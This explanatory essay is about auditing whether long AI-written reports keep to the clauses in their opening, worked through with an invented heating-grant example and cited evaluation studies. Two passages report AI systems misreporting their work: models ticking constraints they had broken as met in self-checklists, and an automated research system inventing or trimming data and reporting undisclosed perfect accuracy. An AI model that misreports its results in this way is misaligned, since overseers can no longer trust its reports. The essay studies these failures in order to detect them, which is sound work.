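# Checking whether a long AI-written document kept to its original objective and rules

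## What it means for a document to stay governed by its opening

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write documents that run to tens of thousands of words, such as policy reviews, audits and assessments of applications. Such a document usually begins by stating its purpose and how it will reach its conclusions. The opening may define a term, set a numerical threshold between groups of cases, allow an exception, and state which findings lead to which conclusion. Readers assume that the remaining pages follow these rules. Checking whether they do is a narrower task than judging whether the document is good, and people easily confuse the two.

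A document stays governed by its opening if every later passage follows the statements in the opening that apply to it. The only exception is a change that is stated and explained in the text.

### An invented example

Suppose a local authority asks a model to assess 40 applications for heating grants in a report of about 16,000 words, with one section for each application. The case and its figures are invented. The report's opening contains six clauses, which are statements that control the rest of the report.

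| Clause | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Objective | Choose projects that lower the heating bills of low-income households, not those that save most carbon |
| D1 | Definition | "Low-income" means under £24,000 a year after housing costs |
| T1 | Threshold | At least 60% of the homes served must be low-income (the share test) |
| E1 | Exception | For rural projects of fewer than 50 homes, 40% is enough |
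| T2 | Threshold | The cost is at most £3,000 a home (the cost test) |
| R1 | Decision rule | Fund if the share test and the cost test are both met, refer to a panel if exactly one is, reject if neither is |

An objective is the document's purpose, and it settles choices that no explicit rule covers, such as which conditions to attach to a grant. A definition fixes what a word refers to wherever it occurs. A threshold is a number that divides cases. An exception states when another clause lapses or is replaced. For example, E1 changes the share test for small rural projects but not the cost test. A decision rule connects findings to conclusions.

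The clauses depend on one another. D1 determines which homes count towards the 60% in T1, E1 sometimes replaces that 60%, and R1 determines the verdict from the results of both tests. A section can therefore apply R1 correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because it counted the wrong homes under D1.

### How a model writes the later sections

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the contents of its context window, which holds the instructions and the text it has written so far. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

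Current models have large context windows. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for the model of that name, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists nearly the same figures for that model. At the usual estimate of four tokens to three words, the heating report is about 21,000 tokens long. Either model could write it in one pass, with the exact wording of the six clauses still in the window at the fortieth application.

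Having the clauses in the context window does not guarantee that a model will follow them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, research briefs with hard constraints, then pressed them over six turns to make their proposals more novel and more rigorous. Many of the proposals broke the constraints, even though the models could restate them almost perfectly when asked and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the window. Forgetting therefore cannot explain the result, though the study tested short conversations rather than long documents.

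*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The researchers averaged the attention on the prompt words that stated constraints and tracked that average through a diary of 40 required sections. It rose briefly at the start of each new section. In Qwen2.5-3B it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In Qwen2.5-7B it spiked abnormally high near token 750, just before the model jumped from an early section to the last one. The researchers treat this as a correlation and name other possible causes, such as a lack of long texts in the training data. Both models are small and much older than Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic's *Models overview* lists as current, so the results are better evidence that such a failure can occur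 than that it is common today.

Other systems write one section at a time and never show the model the whole of the earlier text. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes one that writes long reports from confidential files with small models on local machines. For each section the writing model receives four things:

- the outline of that section;
- five passages from the source files;
- one or two sentences about the section before;
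- a running summary of the document so far.

A summarising model updates the running summary after every section. Under this arrangement the summary that reaches application 31 of the heating report has gone through 30 updates since the opening. If each update kept E1 with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that E1 was still there would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. (The 98% is made up; the point is how fast a small loss compounds.)

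A planner can avoid this by copying all six clauses into the outline of every section. *FundingClaw* (2026), a system that drafts grant proposals of 20 to 40 pages, has a partial safeguard. Before each of its three writing stages, it compares section structure, length allocations and research framing with the earlier stages, and it issues corrections if any of these have drifted. It could still miss a change to a threshold like T1, because such a change need not affect any of the three.

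A summary can also replace the opening unintentionally. During a long task with many turns, the software around a model may replace the older part of the session with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists declining response quality in longer conversations as one reason for compaction, and advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt if the default summary loses something that a later turn needs. In OpenAI's version, the compacted item is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer cannot inspect it to check whether E1 is still there.

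How much survives depends partly on the instructions in the summarising prompt. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of compression in software agents, prints a prompt whose output replaces the entire history. That prompt allots one sentence to the task, and its other headings cover files, commands and the current state of the work. For the heating report, that sentence might well be "assess 40 grant applications against the stated criteria", and the criteria themselves would be lost. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. Under that prompt, the model must include constraints and user preferences but also be concise, and an exception that concerns a handful of small rural projects is an obvious thing to leave out.

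### A late section that breaks two clauses

By application 34 the reader is some 13,000 words from the opening. The section might run like this:

> In Application 34, the housing association proposes to replace the storage heaters in 120 flats on the Millbrook Estate, at £2,850 a flat. Tenants describe winters in which the whole family lives in the one room they can afford to heat. The association's income survey covers every flat and found that 66 of the 120 households have less than £28,000 a year after housing costs. So low-income families are a clear majority of those who would benefit, and the scheme meets the share test. The cost is within the limit of £3,000 a home. The recommendation is to fund the scheme because it meets both tests.

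The prose is clear, the figures agree with one another, and the section names both tests and applies R1 correctly to its findings. But D1 sets the line at £24,000, and only 54 households (45%) in the same survey fall below it. T1 requires 60%, or 72 homes, while the section requires only a majority. Millbrook is an urban estate of 120 flats, so E1 does not exempt it. The scheme therefore fails the share test and passes the cost test, and under R1 it goes to the panel.

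Both breaches were needed to produce the wrong verdict. The proper definition gives 45%, which is not a majority and so fails even the lax threshold, and the 55% from the lax definition is still below the proper threshold of 60%. Someone who corrected either breach would have arrived at the panel without noticing the other.

### The ways a clause fails

In both breaches at Millbrook, the section contradicts a clause in the opening by using an incompatible rule, £28,000 instead of £24,000 in one case and a majority instead of 60% in the other. A section can also break a clause by loosening it. One that finds 57% low-income homes and passes the scheme as "in effect at the 60% level" keeps T1 as the rule but treats a near miss as a pass. Kruthof makes much the same distinction between constraints that a proposal violates and constraints that it stretches, and his results show that the boundary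 can shift with the prompt. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the assessor, 91.1% of the runs in which a model broke a constraint it had correctly restated counted as mere stretches. Under a more sceptical prompt, which he tried on five of the models, 87.0% of such runs scored worse than a stretch.

A dropped clause is harder to notice. Suppose a rural scheme has 30 homes, 15 of them low-income, and a section fails it on the share test because 50% is under 60%. The threshold is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the section has left out E1, which lowers the threshold to 40% for this scheme. The opposite mistake is to apply a clause outside its scope, such as allowing E1's 40% for a rural project of 80 homes or an urban one of 45. Because the 40% figure appears in the opening, a reader who only vaguely remembers it may well miss the error.

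The most deceptive failure is to recite a clause without applying it. The Millbrook section could have begun, "The scheme must serve at least 60% low-income homes", and then gone on exactly as it does. Kruthof found something similar when he asked models to end their proposals with a checklist. In 229 cases, the checklist included a constraint that the proposal had broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. All five models in that analysis were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Restating a clause in a late section is therefore weak evidence that the clause still affects that section.

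*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) identifies similar failures in medicine, where a clinician has to follow a protocol as well as reach a diagnosis. It describes models that leave out a mandatory step, reinterpret a variable from the original task, or make one error at a critical step of an otherwise plausible explanation. The Millbrook section likewise reinterprets a term from its original task, "low-income".

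### Slip and drift

A slip is a single breach, after which the document follows the clause again. If application 35 goes back to £24,000, the mistake at Millbrook was a slip, and correcting that section fixes it. Drift is a lasting change, in which later passages follow an altered clause or none. If applications 35 to 40 all use £28,000, the report is in effect using a new definition that nobody adopted. The Millbrook section reads the same in either case, so telling them apart requires checking the later applicable passages, meaning those where D1 should have an effect.

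Writing section by section can easily turn a slip into drift. Singh's running summary preserves what appear to be established facts, and a summary written after application 34 could well record that low-income means under £28,000. The error would then become a premise of the next section.

Drift can be sudden, although the word suggests a gradual change. Kruthof scored two models turn by turn. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 88% of the fall in adherence between the first and fifth turns came at the second turn, and adherence stayed roughly level after that. A lasting change is not drift if the document declares it. Suppose the report stated at application 20 that it would use £25,000 from then on because the official statistics had changed. A reader could object to that amendment, and ask what becomes of the first 19 verdicts, but would know that it had happened.

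### Truth, coherence and style

Whether a report keeps to its opening doesn't depend on whether its facts are right. Singh's system contains a fact-checker that splits each section into single claims, retrieves passages from the source files, and has a second model label each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. A section passes if at least 80% of its claims are supported. The Millbrook section would very probably pass, since the number of flats, the cost and the 66 households under £28,000 all come straight from the application. If the model writing the section had instead misread the survey and reported 80 households under £24,000, it would have computed 67%, found both tests met and recommended funding. The section would then have followed every clause but reached the wrong verdict because of the misread figure.

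A document can also be coherent without following its opening. Seven consecutive sections that all use £28,000 agree with one another, and a reader who started at application 34 would notice nothing wrong. *CA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to retrieve evidence for long structured documents, makes the related point that a system can retrieve only relevant passages and still miss evidence that the document's rules require.

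Good style tends to hide broken rules, and sometimes style is given priority in the instructions. In *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, the writing model's prompt ranks natural flow and readability above satisfying every constraint and includes an instruction not to mention the constraints in the text. That may be sensible for a short story, but in a grant report it would leave readers little chance of seeing what rule the writer used.

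People increasingly give such assessments to a language model, called a model judge or "LLM-as-a-judge". The meaning of its verdict depends on what it was told to look for. Singh had GPT-4o compare pairs of outputs for coherence, relevance and writing quality, and repeated each comparison with the order swapped because judges tend to favour one position. Those instructions don't require the judge to check D1, so it could prefer the Millbrook section to a clumsier one that sends the scheme to the panel. The judge in *UNSPECIFIC* receives a text with a numbered list of constraints and must assess every constraint on a separate line. If the list contained the six clauses, the judge would at least have to compare £28,000 with £24,000.

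## Why a quality score does not answer the question

The judges in Singh's study and in *UNSPECIFIC* did different tasks. A judge who gives a holistic score, which is one grade for the whole text, relies on a general idea of what makes a report good, while a judge who checks adherence compares the report with the specific clauses. The two reviews of the heating report compare as follows.

| | Quality review | Adherence review |
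|---|---|---|
| What the assessor holds while reading | The report, perhaps the request, and general standards such as clarity and depth | The report and the six clauses, each with its scope |
| Unit judged | The whole report | One clause in one passage where it applies |
| What counts as failure | A weakness that spoils the overall impression | Any departure from a clause that the report does not declare |
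| Likely finding on Millbrook | A clear section with a reasoned verdict | Breaches of D1 and T1; the scheme belongs before the panel |

The quality reviewer has seen the clauses too, because they are on the report's first page, but the job doesn't require going back 13,000 words to compare the income limit at Millbrook with D1. A quality review also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A reviewer can reasonably decide that thorough evidence outweighs a dull introduction, but 39 correct sections don't correct the Millbrook verdict, which would commit the authority to £342,000.

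The adherence review is also incomplete. A shallow, badly written report would pass if it applied all six clauses correctly, and so would a report that correctly applied foolish clauses. The authority needs to know about both quality and adherence, and it can't infer one from the other.

### Top grades for outputs that miss part of the request

*Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) measures how much a holistic score can differ from an item-by-item score. Peng wrote 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. The full prompt for each task specified eight items, such as the purpose, the audience, the method and the quantities. Seven other versions each left out one item, but never the subject of the task. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi answered the prompts in Chinese. The first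 three also answered English and Japanese translations, for a total of 2,880 outputs.

DeepSeek-V3 scored all the outputs. It first gave each output a holistic score from 1 to 5 for how well it met the goal, without being told which item, if any, was missing from the prompt. It then compared the output with the full specification and marked each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The fidelity score is the weighted average of these marks, Σ wᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the mark for item i and wᵢ is the item's weight for that type of task. The weights add up to 1.

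Peng then counted the outputs that had a holistic score of 5 and a fidelity score below 0.8. They made up 25.7% of the 1,440 Chinese outputs and 58.6% of the 634 English outputs that had both scores. A business analysis by DeepSeek-V3 received a 5 although it used neither of the two analytical methods in the full specification. A technical document also received a 5 although its target audience was entirely missing. The holistic scores did little to distinguish between outputs, since 84.7% of the Chinese outputs got the top score.

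Two people, both research collaborators, also scored 60 of the outputs. On the fidelity score, their average and the judge's score had a rank correlation of 0.695 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On the holistic score the correlation was only 0.251, which was not statistically significant. The holistic scores for the four groups in the sample were:

| Outputs | Number | Judge's mean | People's mean | Gap |
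|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.12 | 1.88 |
| Top score, fidelity 0.9 or more | 15 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 1.10 |
| Written from the full prompt | 10 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 1.00 |
| Score of 3 or lower | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Peng takes the 1.88-point gap as confirmation that outputs with a top score and low fidelity have real deficits. But people also scored the well-matched outputs 1.10 points lower than the judge did, so the judge's general leniency may explain more than half of the gap. The human scores alone are better evidence. People gave the low-fidelity outputs 3.12 and the well-matched ones 3.90, a difference of 0.78 that the judge's leniency cannot explain. They also scored the low-fidelity outputs almost the same as those the judge had scored 3 or lower.

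Even this evidence is weak. The two people agreed on holistic scores hardly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.006), and their average scores for the lowest group were 2.4 and 3.6. They also marked every output item by item, so they may have had the missing item in mind when they gave the overall score. The correlation of 0.251 may also be low because the judge gave exactly 5 to at least 40 of the 60 outputs, which left little variation to correlate with anything else.

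The study's design is the more serious limitation when checking whether a long report drifted from its original instructions. Seven of every eight prompts lacked an item, and a model cannot drift from an instruction it never received. In *Intent Signal Theory*, a companion paper limited to single exchanges, Peng (2026) accordingly attributes such failures to what the user left out of the prompt. The study shows that a judge without the full specification can give top marks to a text that lacks part of it, but provides very little evidence about whether a writer who has the specification will stop following it.

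The missing item may not be what lowered the fidelity scores. Peng tested whether removing an item reduces fidelity, and the data supported this in only 17% of the Chinese comparisons, 22% of the Japanese and none of the English. The ten sampled outputs written from full prompts averaged 0.852 on the judge's fidelity score, which suggests that models sometimes fell short on items that the prompt included. Peng does not separately report how often such outputs still got a 5, which would be the most useful figure here. Peng co-founded a company that develops tools for writing structured prompts, and declares this interest in the paper.

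Peng's distinction between filling a slot and filling it with the right content also applies to the heating report. Every slot in the Millbrook section is filled, but the income limit is given as £28,000 when it should be £24,000. A judge has to know the correct figure to notice the error, because £28,000 is a plausible limit for low income.

### A consistency check that leaves out terminology

Some grading schemes measure consistency, but that measure may not cover D1. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 research tasks for systems that write illustrated reports, and uses GPT-5.2 to grade the results. Under "Factual & Logical Consistency", GPT-5.2 must count the places where a report contradicts itself, but must not evaluate whether key terms are used consistently unless the difference leads to a direct contradiction about the same object or result.

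The exclusion makes sense because a report that alternates between "heating grant" and "heating subsidy" has not contradicted itself, and a judge that counted every synonym would make the real conflicts hard to find. The separate instructions for writing quality do cover terminology, but they limit the judge to formatting, such as spelling and capitalisation. The heating report would do well on that check because it spells "low-income" the same way in all 40 sections.

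A strict judge might still catch the breach in Millbrook. Under the consistency instructions, a report contradicts itself if its later reasoning clearly violates a premise or condition it has stated. The report's opening sets the limit at £24,000 and the section reasons from £28,000, which fits that description. But it also fits the description of a term used in two senses, which the judge should ignore unless a direct contradiction results. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether the breach counts.

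If the judge did count the breach, the score would barely change. A report with no contradictions gets 10 points for consistency, one with one or two gets 9, and one with three or four gets 8. The judge counts repeated instances of the same contradiction once, so a report would get 9 whether it used £28,000 only at Millbrook, which is a slip, or in each of the last seven sections, which is drift. Consistency is one of five measures of the text, and their average makes up half of the overall score, so losing one point lowers the text score by 2 points out of 100 and the overall score by 1 point out of 100.

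Among the nine systems tested on the benchmark, Ma and colleagues' own agent running on Claude-4.5-Sonnet had the highest overall score, 74.4, but the lowest consistency score, 76.2, which on their scale means roughly four contradictions a report. Manus-1.6 was the most consistent at 92.4 and scored 69.7 overall. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. They also found that as tasks became more complex, reports generally satisfied less of the task's checklist, while their analysis tended to become deeper and broader. Averaging those two measures would partly hide the drop in checklist completion, which is the change that matters for adherence.

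The benchmark is meant to rank systems, so this is not an objection to it. Averaged over the 100 tasks, the automated overall scores of eight systems had a correlation of 0.997 with people's scores. But an error in one report hardly affects an average over 100, so that agreement is no evidence that the judge would notice one wrong income limit in one report.

### Comparing a finished text with what was fixed beforehand

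Medicine has an older example of the same problem. Before a clinical trial, researchers state in a public registry or a protocol which outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot pick the most flattering ones afterwards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked whether trials in five leading journals had kept to those statements. All five endorsed CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials.

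*COMPare* covered 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a later study, reports that COMPare found 354 prespecified outcomes that were never reported and 357 new outcomes that the articles added without disclosing the change. That is an average of more than five of each per trial, although the counts combine main and minor outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues aimed to publish a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials. They also tracked how editors and trialists responded, to learn why misreporting persisted despite public commitments to address it.

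Editors had judged these articles good enough for some of the most selective journals in medicine. The discrepancies came to light when someone compared each article with the plan that preceded it. The parallel with the heating report is loose, because trial researchers can have a motive for switching outcomes and their plans are in separate documents. A reviewer of the heating report has the clauses in the same file, which makes the comparison easier, but the reviewer still has to make it.

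*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them without human help. In some trials, the researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in the data they supplied, so a method could be expected to reach at most 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code, reported 100% in three of 20 runs. All three were among the runs in which the researchers found that it had cut down the supplied data or invented its own. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

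The same system did not always use the measures it was told to use. The task defined two versions of accuracy, but in 16 of 40 runs the system used neither and reported something else, such as the F1 score (a different standard measure) or a measure it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that it was choosing the most flattering figure, but an arbitrary substitution departs from the task as much as a self-serving one.

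They then tested whether a model could detect such problems from the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, leakage of test data into training, misuse of measures, and selective reporting of the best results. For each fault, it assessed 200 projects, half of them faulty. In one condition, it received the task description, the detection rules and the finished paper. In the other, it also received the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step.

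| Evidence given to the model | Correct overall | Faulty projects found | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped with all four faults, most of all with leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers built the test. Leakage was rare or absent in the systems' own output, so they planted it by editing the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, no reader could have found it there. Even with all the records, the model flagged 30% of sound projects, so a person would need to review its reports.

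Gemini had the task and the detection rules in both conditions, so the rules are not enough when the text conceals what the writer did. The Millbrook section reveals its breach of D1 by printing the £28,000 figure. If it had said only that 66 of the 120 households were low-income, a reader who knew D1 would not have noticed the breach. Only the income survey would have shown that the correct number was 54.

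### Rubrics that include the clauses

An obvious reply is to give the judge the clauses. A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can include "low-income means under £24,000 after housing costs, in every section". In most of the failures above, the judges lacked the specification or had instructions to look at something else. On this view, the criteria were badly chosen, and a better rubric would fix the problem without a separate review.

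Peng's results largely support this reply. DeepSeek-V3 gave both scores, so the item-by-item marks did not come from a more capable judge. For those marks, it had the full specification and eight separate questions to answer. People agreed more closely with it and with each other on that task, with a correlation of 0.478 between their fidelity scores. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues includes a similar measure. Its creators wrote a checklist of verifiable items for each task. The judge has to find the relevant section for each item, mark it 0, 0.5 or 1, and quote evidence for the mark. If D1 were on that list, the judge would have to look for an income limit.

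A rubric that asks about each clause can be enough for a short document. Suppose the authority wanted a two-page assessment of Millbrook alone. Each clause would apply in one or two places, and six questions would cover nearly everything an adherence review could find. The judge would have to report six separate answers, and any breach would have to block approval, however good the rest of the text was. Someone would also have to measure how often the judge misses a breach, for instance by planting breaches in the text. A rubric used this way is effectively an adherence review. It also works in a long report for a clause that applies only once, such as a rule for the final ranking of projects.

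In the full heating report, D1 applies in 40 places but would have one line in the rubric. Suppose the report applies it correctly the first 33 times, then uses £28,000 in the last seven sections. A judge who checked only the first relevant section would give D1 full marks. A more thorough judge would presumably mark it as partly satisfied (0.5), and the report would score 92% if the other five clauses got full marks. Seven errors scattered through the report would get the same mark as this drift at the end.

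A finer count does not help much if it is still reduced to one number. D1, T1, T2 and R1 must be checked for every application, which makes 160 checks. If D1 is wrong in the last seven sections and everything else is correct, the report passes 153 checks, or 95.6%. Few people would read that figure as a warning, even though D1 failed in all of the last seven sections. Peng's fidelity score has the same weakness. If all eight items carried equal weight, an output that completely ignored one and satisfied the rest would score 0.875, which is above Peng's cut-off of 0.8 and so would not count as a deficit.

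A quality score can also miss rules that first appear in the report itself. The checklists that Ma and colleagues used restate the user's task and are not allowed to go beyond it, which is sensible for checking whether a system did what the user asked. But the authority may have asked only for an assessment of 40 applications that favours low-income households. The £24,000 limit, the 60% and the exception for small rural projects could all have been introduced in the report's opening. A checklist based on the request would omit all three, so a report that abandoned them could still get full marks. To catch that, someone has to take the criteria from the opening as well as from the request.

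## Turning the opening into a list of clauses that can be checked

A reviewer can do this with a clause list, which is a written record of every clause, where it applies and how to test it. The work has five steps:

1. Mark every statement that controls the rest of the report.
2. Split any statement that contains more than one rule.
3. For each clause, record its exact words, kind, scope, trigger, expected effect, precedence over other clauses and test.
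4. Ask whoever set the task to settle ambiguities.
5. Fix the list, and only then read the assessments.

### Marking and splitting

Suppose the heating report opens like this:

> This report assesses 40 applications. Its aim is to lower the heating bills of low-income households, not to save the most carbon. A household is low-income if it has under £24,000 a year after housing costs. At least 60% of the homes a project serves must be low-income, or 40% for rural projects of fewer than 50 homes. A project may cost at most £3,000 a home. The authority should fund projects that meet both tests, refer those that meet exactly one to a panel, and reject those that meet neither.

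To decide whether a statement controls the rest, the reviewer can ask whether changing it would make any later passage wrong. The £24,000 figure goes on the list because changing it to £28,000 would do so. A background remark about energy prices stays off the list, since no later passage depends on it.

The fourth sentence contains three clauses, T1, E1 and T2, and splitting it carelessly can change what they mean. E1 exempts only projects that are both rural and smaller than 50 homes. Listing rural projects and small projects as separate exemptions would exempt an urban project of 45 homes. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating grading criteria, sensibly gives independent requirements separate criteria but keeps elements together if they only make sense in combination.

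Qualifiers are easy to lose as well. If the entry for D1 left out "after housing costs", a section could compare income before housing costs with £24,000 and still pass, even though it missed households whose rent takes them below that amount. *RubricArmor* (2026), another study of generated criteria, gives an example of an underspecified criterion that lets an incorrect response pass.

A list can also split rules too finely. R1 has three outcomes, but only one can apply to a project, so R1 should stay as one entry. If a reviewer gave each outcome its own entry and counted the two that don't apply as met in every section, the report that gets only D1 wrong in its last seven sections would pass 97.1% of its checks instead of 95.6%. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes this effect in fact-checking, where splitting one claim into a different number of parts changes its score.

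### The complete list

The scope and trigger fields are easy to confuse. The scope is the range of cases a clause covers, and the trigger is what must appear in a passage for the clause to matter there. A clause applies to a passage when the passage is within its scope and contains its trigger.

| Clause and kind | Exact words | Scope | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1, objective | "to lower the heating bills of low-income households, not to save the most carbon" | Whole report | A choice that the other clauses leave open |
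| D1, definition | "low-income if it has under £24,000 a year after housing costs" | Whole report | Any count or description of low-income homes |
| T1, threshold | "At least 60% of the homes served must be low-income" | All projects outside E1's scope | The share test |
| E1, exception | "40% is enough for rural projects of fewer than 50 homes" | Projects that are rural and have at most 49 homes | The share test |
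| T2, threshold | "at most £3,000 a home" | All projects | The cost test |
| R1, decision rule | "fund projects that meet both tests, refer those that meet exactly one to a panel, and reject those that meet neither" | All projects | The verdict |

The remaining fields describe what should happen in an applicable passage and how to find out whether it did.

| Clause | Expected effect | Precedence | Test |
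|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The choice favours lower bills for low-income households | Yields to all other clauses | Would the passage read differently if saving carbon were the aim? |
| D1 | Only households under £24,000 after housing costs count | Applies inside T1 and E1 | Do the income limit and the basis match? Does the count match the survey? |
| T1 | A share below 60% fails | Yields to E1 | Does the section compare its own share with 60%? |
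| E1 | A share of 40% or more passes | Replaces the 60% in T1 and nothing else | Are both conditions true? If so, does the section use 40%? |
| T2 | A cost above £3,000 a home fails | E1 does not affect it | Does the section compare its own cost per home with £3,000? |
| R1 | The verdict follows from the two results | Prevails over O1 | Does the verdict match the section's own results? |

The tests for T1, T2 and R1 use the section's own figures, so that one mistake doesn't count several times. The Millbrook section breaches T1 as well as D1 because even its own figure for the share is below 60%. If the £28,000 limit had produced a share of 65%, the section would have breached only D1. *DIALEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating how well models follow instructions, sets a similar condition. Each requirement has a type, must be indivisible, and must not implicitly satisfy another.

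The list has to cover the method as well as the verdict. The instructions in *Rubricon* favour criteria about whether an answer is right over criteria about how someone derived it. That suits many grading tasks, but a section that uses £28,000 breaches D1 even if it reaches the correct verdict.

Precedence between clauses prevents false alarms. A checker that treated T1 and E1 as independent requirements would report a breach of T1 whenever a section correctly passed a small rural project with a share between 40% and 60%. R1 also takes precedence over O1. A project might cut bills dramatically at £3,400 a home, but O1 doesn't allow the report to fund it, because T2 and R1 already determine the outcome.

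### What "homes served" means

T1 depends on the phrase "homes served", which the opening doesn't define. Suppose a housing association asks for £168,000 to replace the boiler in a town-centre block of 60 flats and fit new radiators in 40 of them. Low-income households live in 33 of the 60 flats, including 27 of the 40 that would get radiators.

| Homes counted | Low-income share | Cost per home | Verdict |
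|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 flats with new radiators | 67.5%, test met | £4,200, test not met | Panel |
| All 60 flats on the boiler | 55%, test not met | £2,800, test met | Panel |

If the section uses the same reading for both tests, the project goes to the panel under either reading. But if the share is calculated with 40 homes and the cost with 60, the project meets both tests and the section recommends funding. Using 60 for the share and 40 for the cost leads to rejection. In a rural block, the count would also determine whether E1 applies, because the threshold of 50 homes falls between the two counts.

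The authority might answer that, in all three clauses, it means every home whose bills the work would lower. If the answer arrives before the model writes the report, it can go into the instructions. The reviewer should record a later answer beside the original words, because the model wrote without it. In that case, counting the 40 flats throughout the report is defensible, but switching between readings is not. If nobody can answer, the reviewer can list both readings and report a breach where a section fails under both or where the report mixes them.

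### Making the objective testable

O1 contains no number to check the text against, so the reviewer tests it by naming a rival objective and writing down what the text would say differently if the rival were the aim. The opening supplies one such rival: saving carbon. R1 determines the verdicts, so they can't distinguish the two objectives. The reviewer looks instead at choices that the explicit rules leave open.

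| Open choice | If the aim is lower bills | If the aim is saving carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a grant for heat pumps | Tenants must get a tariff that keeps their bills below the present level | The landlord must remove every gas boiler |
| Advice to the panel on a project just over the cost limit | Approve it if each household would save enough money | Approve it if the carbon saved per pound is high enough |
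| First job in an uninsulated building | Insulate the loft | Insulate the loft |

A checker can tell from the first two choices which objective a section follows, but not from the third, because insulation serves both aims and the text would be the same either way. A section may mention carbon without breaching O1, as long as carbon isn't the deciding reason for the choice.

### Who writes the list, and when

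A reviewer who writes the list after reading the assessments may fit the list to the assessments. After reading the Millbrook section, for example, the reviewer could easily misremember T1 as "most homes must be low-income", which Millbrook would pass. The reviewer might also list only the clauses whose breach they had noticed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *RubricBench*, a test set of 1,147 pairs of responses with grading criteria, by having annotators write the criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses. A reviewer who later finds a missed clause should still add it, mark it as late, and check it against every application, starting with the first.

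A model can extract the list, but it may leave clauses out. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable task, splitting seven software specifications, 31,454 words in total, into single statements. They used several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, and told the model doing the splitting to preserve qualifiers, conditions, bounds and scope. The extracted statements were typically faithful to the source, with median scores between 0.96 and 0.99 on an automatic measure with a maximum of 1, but they covered between 35.6% and 93.5% of the source.

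That gap is dangerous for a clause list. A list that reproduced five clauses word for word but left out E1 would still be faithful, and nobody using it would look for a dropped exception. The lowest figure may overstate how much content disappeared, though, because Ayon and colleagues attribute many of the losses in their whole process to how finely the evidence was divided rather than to hallucination or faulty parsing.

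The reviewer therefore has to check the list against the opening in both directions. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires that the parts of a split do not overlap and together cover everything in the source. For a one-page opening, a person can check coverage by crossing out the words that each entry accounts for and reading what remains. If someone has also made a reference list by hand, the two lists can be compared numerically with the measures in *RubricRAG* (2026), which are the share of reference criteria that the model missed, the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the reference, and how much the model's criteria repeat one another.

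Zhang and colleagues found a 27% gap in accuracy between judging with model-written criteria and judging with human-written criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) attributes the gap to models favouring surface features, such as format and length, and neglecting implicit constraints. The gap probably overstates the risk for the heating report, because many of the criteria the models missed were requirements that a person would infer, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly, whereas all six clauses are explicit.

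The survey also reports that generated criteria are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Extracting the list with two different models and examining every disagreement is therefore a better way to find omissions than running one model twice. Consensus is a poor way to settle those disagreements because it can remove clauses that are in the opening. In the protocol used by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators worked independently and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on, removing ambiguous ones. That produces a clean benchmark, but it would drop E1 if only one reader spotted it.

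### Building the checks before the text exists

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids extraction almost entirely. The paper describes deriving a checklist from existing material as error-prone, and warns that broad checklists are hard to verify while very detailed ones focus too much on corner cases. For most of the benchmark's seven tasks, scripts instead draw settings such as the amount of data and the strictness of the requirements, then generate the source material together with the constraints that the model must meet and a verifier for each constraint. The verifier is either the correct answer or a check that the output has to pass.

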